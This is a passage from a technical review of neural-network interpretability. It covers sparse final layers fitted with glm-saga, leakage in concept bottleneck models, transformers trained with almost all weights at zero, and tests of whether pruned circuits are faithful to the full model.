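Suppose the unpenalised weights are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ is split equally, so $\alpha = 0.5$ and each part has strength 0.1. The first two weights become (0.9 − 0.1)/1.1 ≈ 0.73 and (0.3 − 0.1)/1.1 ≈ 0.18. The third is below the threshold of 0.1 and becomes 0.

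Changing $\lambda$ gives a series of layers called the regularisation path. In the example, the largest of the three weights becomes nonzero when $\lambda$ falls below 1.8, the next below 0.6 and the last below 0.1. Friedman and colleagues suggest lowering $\lambda$ in about 100 steps to a thousandth of its starting value, and beginning each step from the previous solution. Wong and colleagues do the same and then choose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best.

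Existing programs were too slow for this. Friedman and colleagues' own program, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time, which is hard to run in parallel. Wong and colleagues wrote a solver called glm-saga, which repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the error on a small batch of examples.
2. Make it less noisy by comparing it with the gradients stored when the solver last used those examples, and with the average over all examples.
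3. Move the weights along the corrected gradient.
4. Apply the threshold and the shrinkage from the formula above, scaled to the size of the step.

In a linear model, an example's gradient is its input vector multiplied by one error per class. The solver stores only the errors because the full gradients would not fit in memory. This reduces storage from two million numbers per ImageNet photograph to 1,000. With 50,000 images, glm-saga took 33 minutes on a graphics card, and glmnet took nearly 13 hours on an ordinary processor. The full ImageNet path took about six hours.

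### Accuracy with few features per class

Wong and colleagues tested image classifiers on ImageNet and on ten types of scene (Places-10). They also tested BERT, an early language model, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and detecting abusive comments. The two right-hand columns give the accuracy when each layer is limited to its ten most heavily weighted features for images, or five for text.

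| Task | Ordinary layer | Sparse layer | Ordinary, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 72.24% | 58.46% | 69.78% |
| Places-10 | 83.30% | 77.40% | 83.60% | 77.40% |
| Film reviews | 91.51% | 90.37% | 53.10% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 82.47% | 55.35% | 82.33% |
| Insults | 72.72% | 77.14% | 50.00% | 75.80% |

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to stay close to the original accuracy, and fewer than ten were enough for toxic comments. Accuracy fell most on Places-10, by about six percentage points.

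The restricted columns show why it isn't enough to read the largest weights of an ordinary layer. On film reviews, its top five features alone do little better than chance, while the remaining features reach 91.28%. Places-10 is an exception because the ordinary layer's top ten features are sufficient, but they aren't necessary, since the remaining features reach 81.20%.

### Three experiments with people

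Wong and colleagues then tested whether sparse layers are easier to understand by giving tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Five workers did each task, and the researchers combined their answers with a confidence-weighted vote. The paper reports the number of tasks but not the total number of workers.

In one experiment, workers tried to predict the model's output. They saw five features that the layer uses for an unnamed class, each shown as a synthetic image that excites the feature, along with their weights. They then picked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Over 1,000 tasks per layer, they were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the ordinary one, when guessing would give 33.3%. The advantage remained (57.3% against 30.6%) when the right answer was a photograph of something outside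 the class that the model still scored highly for it.

Part of this gap follows from the design. The sparse layer in this test used about 39 features per class, so five features are a fair sample of its evidence but too few to represent a layer that uses 2,048. That difference is also the practical argument for sparsity, since nobody can look through 2,048 features for every class.

Another experiment looked for spurious correlations, where a model relies on an object's surroundings. For each layer, the researchers picked 1,000 pairs of classes that share a feature and showed workers the photographs from both classes that most activated that feature. Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer, although they attributed a smaller share of these patterns to the surroundings. One feature that counted towards "ballplayer" responded to chain-link fences, and one that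 counted towards "snorkel" responded to water. Adding a fence or water to other photographs made the sparse model predict "ballplayer" or "snorkel", respectively.

The remaining experiment examined the sparse model's errors. Setting a single feature to zero corrected 26% of them, or 5,673 images. Workers saw 1,330 of these images with either the responsible feature or a random one, next to the top feature for the correct class. They judged that the responsible feature matched the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In 60.1% of cases, they thought the responsible feature matched better than the correct class's feature. The experiment didn't include an ordinary layer for comparison, so it shows that people can understand many of the errors but not that sparsity is the reason.

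A sparse layer can also reveal faults in the original model. One of the BERT classifiers had been trained further to stop it from treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. Its sparse layer showed that it now treated them as evidence *against* toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% of the time with the original one, so the original model had the same fault to a somewhat lesser degree.

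### What remains unexplained

The argument for the constraint is that it makes one step of the model fully readable. A person can multiply 20 or 30 activations by their weights, add the results, and see what decided the outcome. Because the sparse model calculates this same sum, the explanation is mechanistically faithful for that step.

The sum doesn't show how the network computed the activations, and the neurons may still be polysemantic. Explaining the features would require constraints on earlier layers too, such as sparse weights throughout the network. In the two experiments with synthetic images, Wong and colleagues used a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because synthetic images generated for ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. The sparse version of this network classified only 57.65% of ImageNet correctly.

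The features also come from training with a dense final layer, so they may not suit a sparse one. *Take 5* (2023) uses glm-saga to select a varied subset of features and then trains them further to fit the sparse layer.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has a layer with one unit for each concept named in advance, such as "red beak". Each unit learns to predict whether its concept is present, and the final layer receives only these predictions. The original 2020 version needed people to label the concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplies the training signal. Its final layer is an elastic net fitted with glm-saga, with $\alpha = 0.99$ and 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. *Show and Tell* (2025) uses the same kind of layer on concepts that the model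 also locates in the image.

A unit named after a concept may also carry other information about the class, which the final layer can use. This is called leakage. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how severe it can be by replacing the concepts with $k$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional activation space. A linear layer on top can then approximate any linear classifier of the original activations, with an upper bound on average squared error that is proportional to $1 - k/d$ and reaches zero at $k = d$.

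High accuracy is no evidence that a model uses its concepts as named, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the activations be $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let the "concepts" be $c_1 = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $c_2 = 3z_1 + z_2$. A classifier that needs $z_1$ can recover it as $-0.2c_1 + 0.4c_2$, regardless of what $c_1$ and $c_2$ are named.

Sparse weights also make it harder to rebuild the original activations from the concepts. A class limited to five concepts, for example, can't combine thousands of them to do so. The theorem does not exactly cover sparse layers, because they can pick the most useful few from a large set of random concepts. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing CBMs at an equal number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. At an NEC of 5, their model, which learns its concepts from an object detector's labels, was 4.27 to 51.09 percentage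 points more accurate than earlier ones on five benchmarks.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that this model leaks too. Each concept is assigned to certain classes in advance, and the training data marks it as present only in images of those classes, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. Sparse weights don't prevent leakage when one concept is enough to identify the class. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the model came close to the ordinary network's accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction, even when the concepts were random words.

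### Concepts taken from the network

De Santis and colleagues take their concepts from the network itself. They train an SAE on its last hidden layer and have GPT-4.1 name each latent from example images. GPT-4.1 then marks each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. They train a new concept layer on these labels instead of using the latents directly, because a latent's name is only a hypothesis about what it detects. A sparse final layer, again fitted with glm-saga, maps the concepts to classes.

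They also count concepts differently. NEC limits the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, for example, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average number of concepts needed to account for 95% of the absolute contributions to a class's score on one image. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three make up 96% of the total, so the count is 3. At an NCC of 5, the accuracies were as follows.

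| Dataset | Ordinary network | De Santis and colleagues | Object-detector concepts, leak removed | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 76.67% | 73.70% | 69.12% | 58.08% |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 79.37% | 72.75% | 64.55% | 61.44% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 72.18% | too expensive | 62.20% |

On ImageNet this is four points below the ordinary network's accuracy. Wong and colleagues lost less than two points in 2021, but their layer had 20 to 30 features per class, and none of those features had a name. With named concepts, a doctor could question a particular step in a diagnosis. In one case the model mistook a skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

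Leakage remains here too. On CUB, real concepts outperformed random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two performed similarly from about 10 upwards. Even at high sparsity, random words did much better than chance. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge that how the concepts are predicted is still a black box, so the limitation of the 2021 method remains, but one layer earlier in the network.

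### Limits on concepts per input

Limiting the number of weights doesn't limit how much information each concept's value can carry. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they contain no information about the image or its class. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The label-free CBM leaks strongly because its final layer uses class information contained in the exact strengths of the concepts. Replacing those strengths with the correct concept values sharply lowers its accuracy.

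*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes replacing the single flat layer with a tree of small decisions, each with its own concepts. Random concepts would then have to separate the classes at every branching point, so leaking the same information through a tree with $m$ branching points would take about $m$ times as many random concepts.

Sparsity itself often seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), accuracy rose only slightly when the number of effective concepts went from 30 to 100 or to all of them. *CI-CBM* (2026), which adds new classes over time, was slightly more accurate with a sparse final layer than with a dense one. Given the leakage results, the small loss of accuracy with 30 concepts is weak evidence that the named concepts are sufficient, since 30 concepts allow more leakage than five.

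Other recent methods choose the concepts separately for each input. *Clarity* (2026) learns which concepts to switch on for each image. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large set of SAE latents and an ordinary classifier. It repeatedly looks for inputs on which its small model differs most from this classifier, and adds a latent that helps explain the difference. It then trains the final layer on the first *k* latents in the resulting list, with *k* chosen at random, so that the model can use fewer latents for easy inputs. Across eight image and text datasets, the models stayed close to the ordinary classifier's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that need no concept labels.

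This brings back a form of activation sparsity, since the limit now applies to the concepts used on each input, along with the problems of SAE latents, such as a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short". Stammer and colleagues recommend having a person check the concepts' names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

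## Training a transformer with almost all weights at zero

A sparse final layer leaves the features that enter it unexplained, because the layers before it are still dense. Gao and colleagues extend sparsity to entire small language models by training transformers from scratch with most weights held at zero. The constraint therefore shapes the model itself rather than a description of it. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

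### The training procedure

The architecture is close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, usually with 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. The models learn to predict the next token of Python code, which GPT-4 models wrote for the purpose. The training algorithm is AdamW, a standard method that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to decide how far to move the weight. Gao and colleagues add one operation to every training step:

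1. AdamW updates all the weights, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The rule also covers the biases and the token embeddings.

Take a layer of four neurons with four inputs each, and a limit of four nonzero weights. One step could look like this, with the AdamW update first and the cut second:

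$$\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0&0&0\\0&0&-0.60&0\\0&0.03&0&0\\0&0&0&0.50\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.89&0.01&-0.02&0\\0.01&-0.01&-0.62&0.02\\0&0.02&0.01&-0.01\\0.04&0&-0.01&0.51\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.89&0&0&0\\0&0&-0.62&0\\0&0&0&0\\0.04&0&0&0.51\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-left entry grew from 0 to 0.04 and displaced the third row's only weight, which had shrunk to 0.02. The displaced weight starts the next step from zero, but AdamW retains its gradient averages, so the weight can return if a single update takes it past the smallest weight that the program keeps.

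The third neuron now has no inputs, so its output is the same for every token. Such dead neurons waste part of the model's width. To make them rarer, Gao and colleagues don't set a weight to zero if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights. They are unsure whether to keep this rule, since it raised the loss and had no clear effect on interpretability.

Training begins with a dense model, and the limit falls linearly until it reaches the target halfway through training, or 80% of the way through for the largest and sparsest models. In the example, the limit would fall from 16 to four, passing ten after a quarter of the training. Sparser models also need larger steps, so the learning rate includes a factor of $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, which grows about 32-fold between a dense model and one with a thousandth of its weights. Without this factor, gradual tightening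 brought no benefit. A bug made the embeddings and biases sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training, and the researchers left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse.

The cut directly limits the number of nonzero weights (the L0 norm), as the top-k rule does for active latents in SAEs, so it needs no L1 penalty and doesn't shrink the weights that remain. Gao and colleagues also tried training with a differentiable approximation of L0, but the loss was slightly higher than with the cut at every level of sparsity.

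Two details of the architecture follow from the sparsity constraint. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each sublayer, and the usual method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average. That turns (3, 0, 0, 0) into (2.25, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75), so channels that were zero no longer are. Gao and colleagues instead use RMSNorm, which only rescales. They also leave one matrix dense. It holds a score for each pair of tokens, about 4.2 million in all, and the model adds the current token's scores directly to its predictions. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

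### Earlier work on pruning

Researchers have been removing weights from networks since around 1990, mainly to make them smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. Early methods used second derivatives to estimate how much the error would rise without each weight. In 2017 Zhu and Gupta trained sparse models by starting with dense ones and gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights allowed. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a randomly initialised dense network contains small subnetworks that can be trained alone to about the same accuracy as the full network. A 2020 method by Evci and colleagues resembles the method described earlier in this section but uses a slightly different rule for choosing which weights to drop.

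Pruning had done little for interpretability. Cao, Sanh and Rush used it in 2021 to isolate the parts of dense language models that a task needs, but Gao and colleagues consider the resulting circuits too large to interpret directly. Small circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, cites earlier experiments in which a network with random weights performed well on vision tasks once the researchers had chosen which parts of it to keep. A subnetwork that does a task is therefore weak evidence that the full network had learned to do it that way.

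Pruning a dense network also happens after its representations have formed. If a concept lies along a direction that involves hundreds of channels, removing connections can damage the concept but won't concentrate it in a few channels. Training with a limit on nonzero weights encourages the network to represent concepts differently from the start.

### Why few connections should separate concepts

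In a dense model, spreading a concept over many residual channels requires no extra connections, since every neuron is already connected to every channel. When the number of nonzero weights is fixed, each connection used for one purpose leaves one fewer for others. Suppose one neuron adds a concept to the residual stream and ten later neurons use it. If the concept has its own channel, writing it takes one weight and reading it takes ten. If it is spread over 100 channels, writing it takes 100 weights and reading it takes 1,000. Using several neurons to compute one concept also takes more weights.

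The limit discourages the model from spreading a concept across many units but doesn't prevent it. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their models are often still spread across several units that also have other functions, especially in harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition among a few units may help the model more than it hurts, or that the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels where large SAEs have millions of latents.

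### The remaining role of activation sparsity

The method combines sparse weights with mild activation sparsity. Wherever a sublayer reads from the residual stream, computes its internal values or writes its result back, the model keeps the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. A sublayer can still read 512 of 2,048 channels for each token, whereas an SAE might use 32 latents out of many thousands. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. With sparse weights, the models could also have more active units before their features became polysemantic.

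Making the weights sparser also made the residual stream sparser, even though no rule limits the stream directly. The stream's values are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured its sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are large. Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of 3, while a channel that is 0 on 99% of tokens and otherwise equally often 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 100. The stream's kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser. This would be expected if concepts were moving onto their own channels, but high kurtosis doesn't mean that the rare large values have a recognisable meaning.

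### Capability against circuit size

Gao and colleagues measure a model's capability by its pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. They measure its interpretability by the size of the circuits behind 20 simple tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, such as a single or a double quote to close a string. An algorithm removes as many units as it can while keeping the task loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They then count the remaining connections and take the geometric mean across tasks, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result.

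The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Among sparse models of the same width, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but increased the loss. Making the models wider, with the same number of layers, improved the tradeoff between loss and circuit size. When the total number of weights grew but the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, both loss and circuit size decreased.

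Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives it more places to put those weights. Four nonzero weights can be arranged in 1,820 ways in a 4-by-4 matrix and in 635,376 ways in an 8-by-8 one. The larger matrix can also reproduce anything the smaller one does if its extra rows and columns are all zeros. Because the same number of weights is spread over more neurons and channels, each has fewer connections on average, which helps to explain the smaller circuits. Training longer on more text also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

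Gao and colleagues also measured interpretability by testing whether units could be treated as simply on or off. They replaced each unit's activation with one of two values and checked how much worse the circuit became. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to do better on this test, although the results were noisy. At a fixed width, models with more nonzero weights did better, the reverse of the result for circuit size. A small circuit may therefore be harder to explain unit by unit than one would expect from its size. For example, in one circuit for counting brackets, a single unit has three activation levels, which correspond to text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

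Drori repeated the main comparison on English instead of Python, with models trained on a collection of simple stories. At a given task loss, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori doubts that the circuits found this way are always the ones the model uses.

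### Interpreting one weight at a time

Circuit size depends on the tasks chosen and on the algorithm used to isolate the circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid both dependencies by asking whether a single nonzero weight has a describable role across all the text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then uses those places to write up to 100 short programs, each meant to specify when the weight matters.

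To score a program, the researchers measure the loss with the weight removed everywhere except where the program applies, and again with it removed only where the program applies. Suppose that removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only where the program applies reduces the rise to 0.002, the program recovers 80% of the effect. If keeping it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.009, those places recover only 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10% = 90%, so this program gets 0.8. A program passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens excludes programs that always apply, which would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

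Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its description held up reliably on ten new text samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (varied text) | 0.4% |

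Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training set. In that comparison, weight sparsity raised the share of weights that passed the test more than sixfold. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed, but most nonzero weights in those models still failed. The test also covers only *when* a weight matters, so a weight can pass even if nobody knows what it contributes.

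### The cost of training

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Multiplying by zero is unnecessary, but graphics processors get most of their speed from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, including the zeros. On an Nvidia H100, Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains only about 33 nonzero weights out of 32,768.

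The alternative is to multiply only the nonzero weights, one by one, on the slower parts of the chip. Gao and colleagues found this faster than using the Tensor Cores only when less than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Requiring two zeros in every group of four weights creates a regular pattern that some Tensor Cores can exploit, but this at most doubles the speed. Future chips would face the same difficulty, because zeros in arbitrary positions require a separate route from memory for each remaining weight, and this wiring takes up space that a chip for dense models can use for arithmetic circuits.

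Training is also inefficient in other ways. Any zero weight can become nonzero again, so each step needs the gradient of every weight, which is calculated by multiplying two dense matrices. AdamW also stores its two averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues tried storing them only for the most important weights, but the models learned less well. Dead neurons also waste compute, as do the early stages of training, when the model is still dense. However, Gao and colleagues found that a much faster transition to sparse weights could reach a similar final loss.

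The computation and memory needed for training grow with the total number of weights, so large models are difficult to train. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights has 50 billion in total, and AdamW stores another 100 billion numbers. Allowing a larger fraction of weights to be nonzero would save computation but produce larger circuits. Gao and colleagues say it is still a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

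Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, worked near that limit with much milder sparsity. They used the same kind of training for models with about 416 million weights, of which 25% to 90% were zero. At 90%, about 42 million nonzero weights remain. But the models only predicted steps in artificial logic proofs, and the study was about methods for comparing circuits, so it doesn't show that larger general models would stay interpretable.

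### Attempts to make sparse training cheaper

Most experiments with sparse training store the full matrix and multiply it by a mask of zeros and ones, which saves nothing. Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026), in *Beyond Masked Sparsity*, instead store only the nonzero weights and their positions, and calculate gradients only for those. For a single layer with 10,000 inputs and outputs, 99% zeros and four examples at a time, their program, SNACK, was about eight times as fast as an ordinary dense layer. The gain did not carry over to training a complete model. They trained the small version of GPT-2 with 99% zeros in its MLP matrices and everything else dense:

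| Version | Perplexity | Peak memory | Training latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 29.7 | 2,032 MB | 39.9 ms |
| 99% zeros, with a mask | 131.9 | 2,261 MB | 41.8 ms |
| 99% zeros, SNACK | 130.3 | 1,366 MB | 70.7 ms |

SNACK used 40% less memory than the mask but took about 70% longer. The rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 29.7 to about 130 also shows how much capability a model loses when it becomes this sparse without becoming wider. SNACK would be hard to combine with Gao and colleagues' procedure as it stands, because that procedure uses the gradients of the zero weights to decide which connections to bring back. Badour and colleagues do not measure interpretability.

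Other work on faster hardware use concerns sparse activations. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, train models with billions of parameters up to 21.9% faster by skipping inactive neurons. More than 99% of the activations in the MLP layers can be zero, compared with 75% in Gao and colleagues' models, but the weights remain dense. Models with sparse activations are becoming practical. For models with few connections, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists both the extra computation and the difficulty of scaling as unsolved.

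Gao and colleagues do not expect to train or fully explain the most capable models this way. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and look for recurring circuits that dense models may share. It would take less compute to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and cover only a narrow range of safety-relevant behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

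## Whether circuits in weight-sparse models are the ones the model uses

Much of the evidence that sparse weights make a model easier to understand comes from small circuits, which researchers find through a separate search after training. This search could return a small group of units that does the task on its own, even though the full model does the task in another way.

### Finding a circuit with masks

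Gao and colleagues describe a circuit as a set of nodes connected by edges. The nodes include single neurons, attention channels, and each place where a sublayer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

The model's weights stay fixed during the search. Each node $i$ has an adjustable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and the node stays in the circuit only if this number is positive. If $a_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar{a}_i$ is its average over the training text, the pruned model uses

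$$a_i' = m_i\,a_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{a}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A removed node therefore still contributes a constant but carries no information about the input. The same on-off mask applies to every prompt and every token. The search adjusts the numbers $\tau_i$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

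which adds the error on the task to a penalty on the number of nodes. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the value from which Gao and colleagues start tuning, removing ten nodes lowers the penalty by 0.001, so it is worthwhile if the task loss rises by less than that. The mask jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it calculates gradients.

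After the search, the program adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit exactly meets the target loss. It also rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores, which tend to be badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is justified in general. They run 256 searches for each pair of model and task to find good settings.

The researchers wrote the 20 Python tasks by hand. In some, the model has to use information from earlier in the code, such as whether a variable holds a string or a set, or whether a loop began with "for" or "while". In another, it has to predict from a file's name whether the file should be opened to read or to write. The sparse model's circuits remained roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's when the researchers set a higher or lower target loss on the tasks.

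These circuits are sufficient for the tasks by construction. To test whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, which severely damaged performance. This rules out circuits made of irrelevant nodes. However, a node whose ablation hurts performance could still do something different in the full model than it does in the circuit.

### The string-closing circuit

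Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and examined each by hand for about a day. The clearest determines whether the model closes a Python string with a single or double quote. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The circuit uses an attention head, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. Each token attends most to the tokens whose keys best match its query, and receives an average of values weighted by that attention.

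In the model's first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type. For example, if the head places 90% of its attention on a single quote with value −1 and the rest on tokens with value 0, the result is −0.9. A negative result makes a closing single quote more likely, and a positive one makes a double quote more likely.

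The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels (one for queries and keys, one for values) have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following its edges, without starting from a task.

They also checked parts of the explanation on the full range of training text. Replacing the query with a constant everywhere raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so treating it as constant is a fair simplification. One of the head's output nodes was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this node because it was especially clean, but others in the circuit also respond to unrelated text.

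### The bracket-counting circuit

Another task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested. The circuit has three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a few residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so its output is the average of the detector's value. It writes this average to a channel that represents list depth.
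3. A later head compares the depth with a threshold and favours two closing brackets if the depth is above it.

An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 on everything else. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit treats it as flat. If a four-token comment with two stray opening brackets comes before the flat list, the average rises to 3/14, or about 0.21, and the circuit treats the list as nested.

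Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and both were right. The unpruned model often closed long nested lists with only one bracket, and these failures closely tracked the activation of the depth channel. A comment containing unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a low task loss, because the search for the circuit did not use such inputs and the predictions could have failed.

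Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. Those models may count brackets in the same way, but long lists may also be hard for small models for other reasons. If so, the success of that prediction would be weaker evidence for this particular circuit.

The circuit is also more complicated than its three-step description suggests. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the description omits 59 other channels and neurons with another 1,217. One omitted attention layer amplifies the depth signal. The researchers removed this layer and rescaled the remaining signal to compensate, but they warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used carelessly. They checked this case by replacing the omitted layer's contribution to the depth channel with a multiple of the earlier layer's signal. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared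 with 0.004 when they removed the contribution.

The remaining circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head matches it to that place and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly disentangled.

### The choice of ablation

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of a proposed circuit than mean ablation, which fixes supposedly irrelevant nodes at their average values. Causal scrubbing requires the circuit to keep working when those nodes are given any value they take on other text, and when activations that supposedly mean the same thing are swapped. Mean ablation can't reveal that a circuit works only while a supposedly irrelevant node stays near its average. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to find circuits that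 survive arbitrary replacement than ones that survive mean ablation, and they don't regard their circuits as fully faithful.

They prefer mean ablation to activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its activation on a paired prompt. In the variable task, paired prompts use the same variable name but different types. Patching therefore leaves information about the name unchanged, so researchers could miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

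The choice of ablation method also affects results for ordinary transformers. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examined three published circuits and identified six ways ablation experiments differ. Under a more precise procedure, two of the circuits were much less faithful than earlier work had reported.

### Four tests of the pruned circuits

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori also tested whether his circuits match the two-layer models they come from. The three tasks were continuing a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach" with the right pronoun, choosing between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names, and predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The circuits' nodes looked interpretable. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually made the circuits smaller.

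Drori then made the pronoun task nonsensical by changing the correct next word to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability above 95% for the "correct" word. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring, but since pruning can produce a circuit for a behaviour the model lacks, it can also produce the wrong circuit for a behaviour the model has.

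The search can do this because choosing which nodes to keep is itself a form of training. There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. It assigned a score to every weight in a random image classifier, trained only the scores, and kept the highest-scoring weights. One resulting subnetwork matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-34, a standard trained classifier. That subnetwork is far larger than Drori's circuits, so the nonsense task is more direct evidence about pruning small circuits.

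These results also weaken part of Gao and colleagues' defence of mean ablation. They argue that pushing a model into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than improve it. This is plausible when the removed nodes are chosen at random, but the search looks for sets of nodes whose removal improves performance.

Drori next compared the attention patterns of a pronoun circuit with those of the full model. The circuit relies on one head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right pronoun because its remaining value nodes are active almost only on names. In a sentence of eight tokens, the head would pass on an eighth of the name's value and almost nothing from the other tokens. But the circuit leaves out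 how the full model finds the name.

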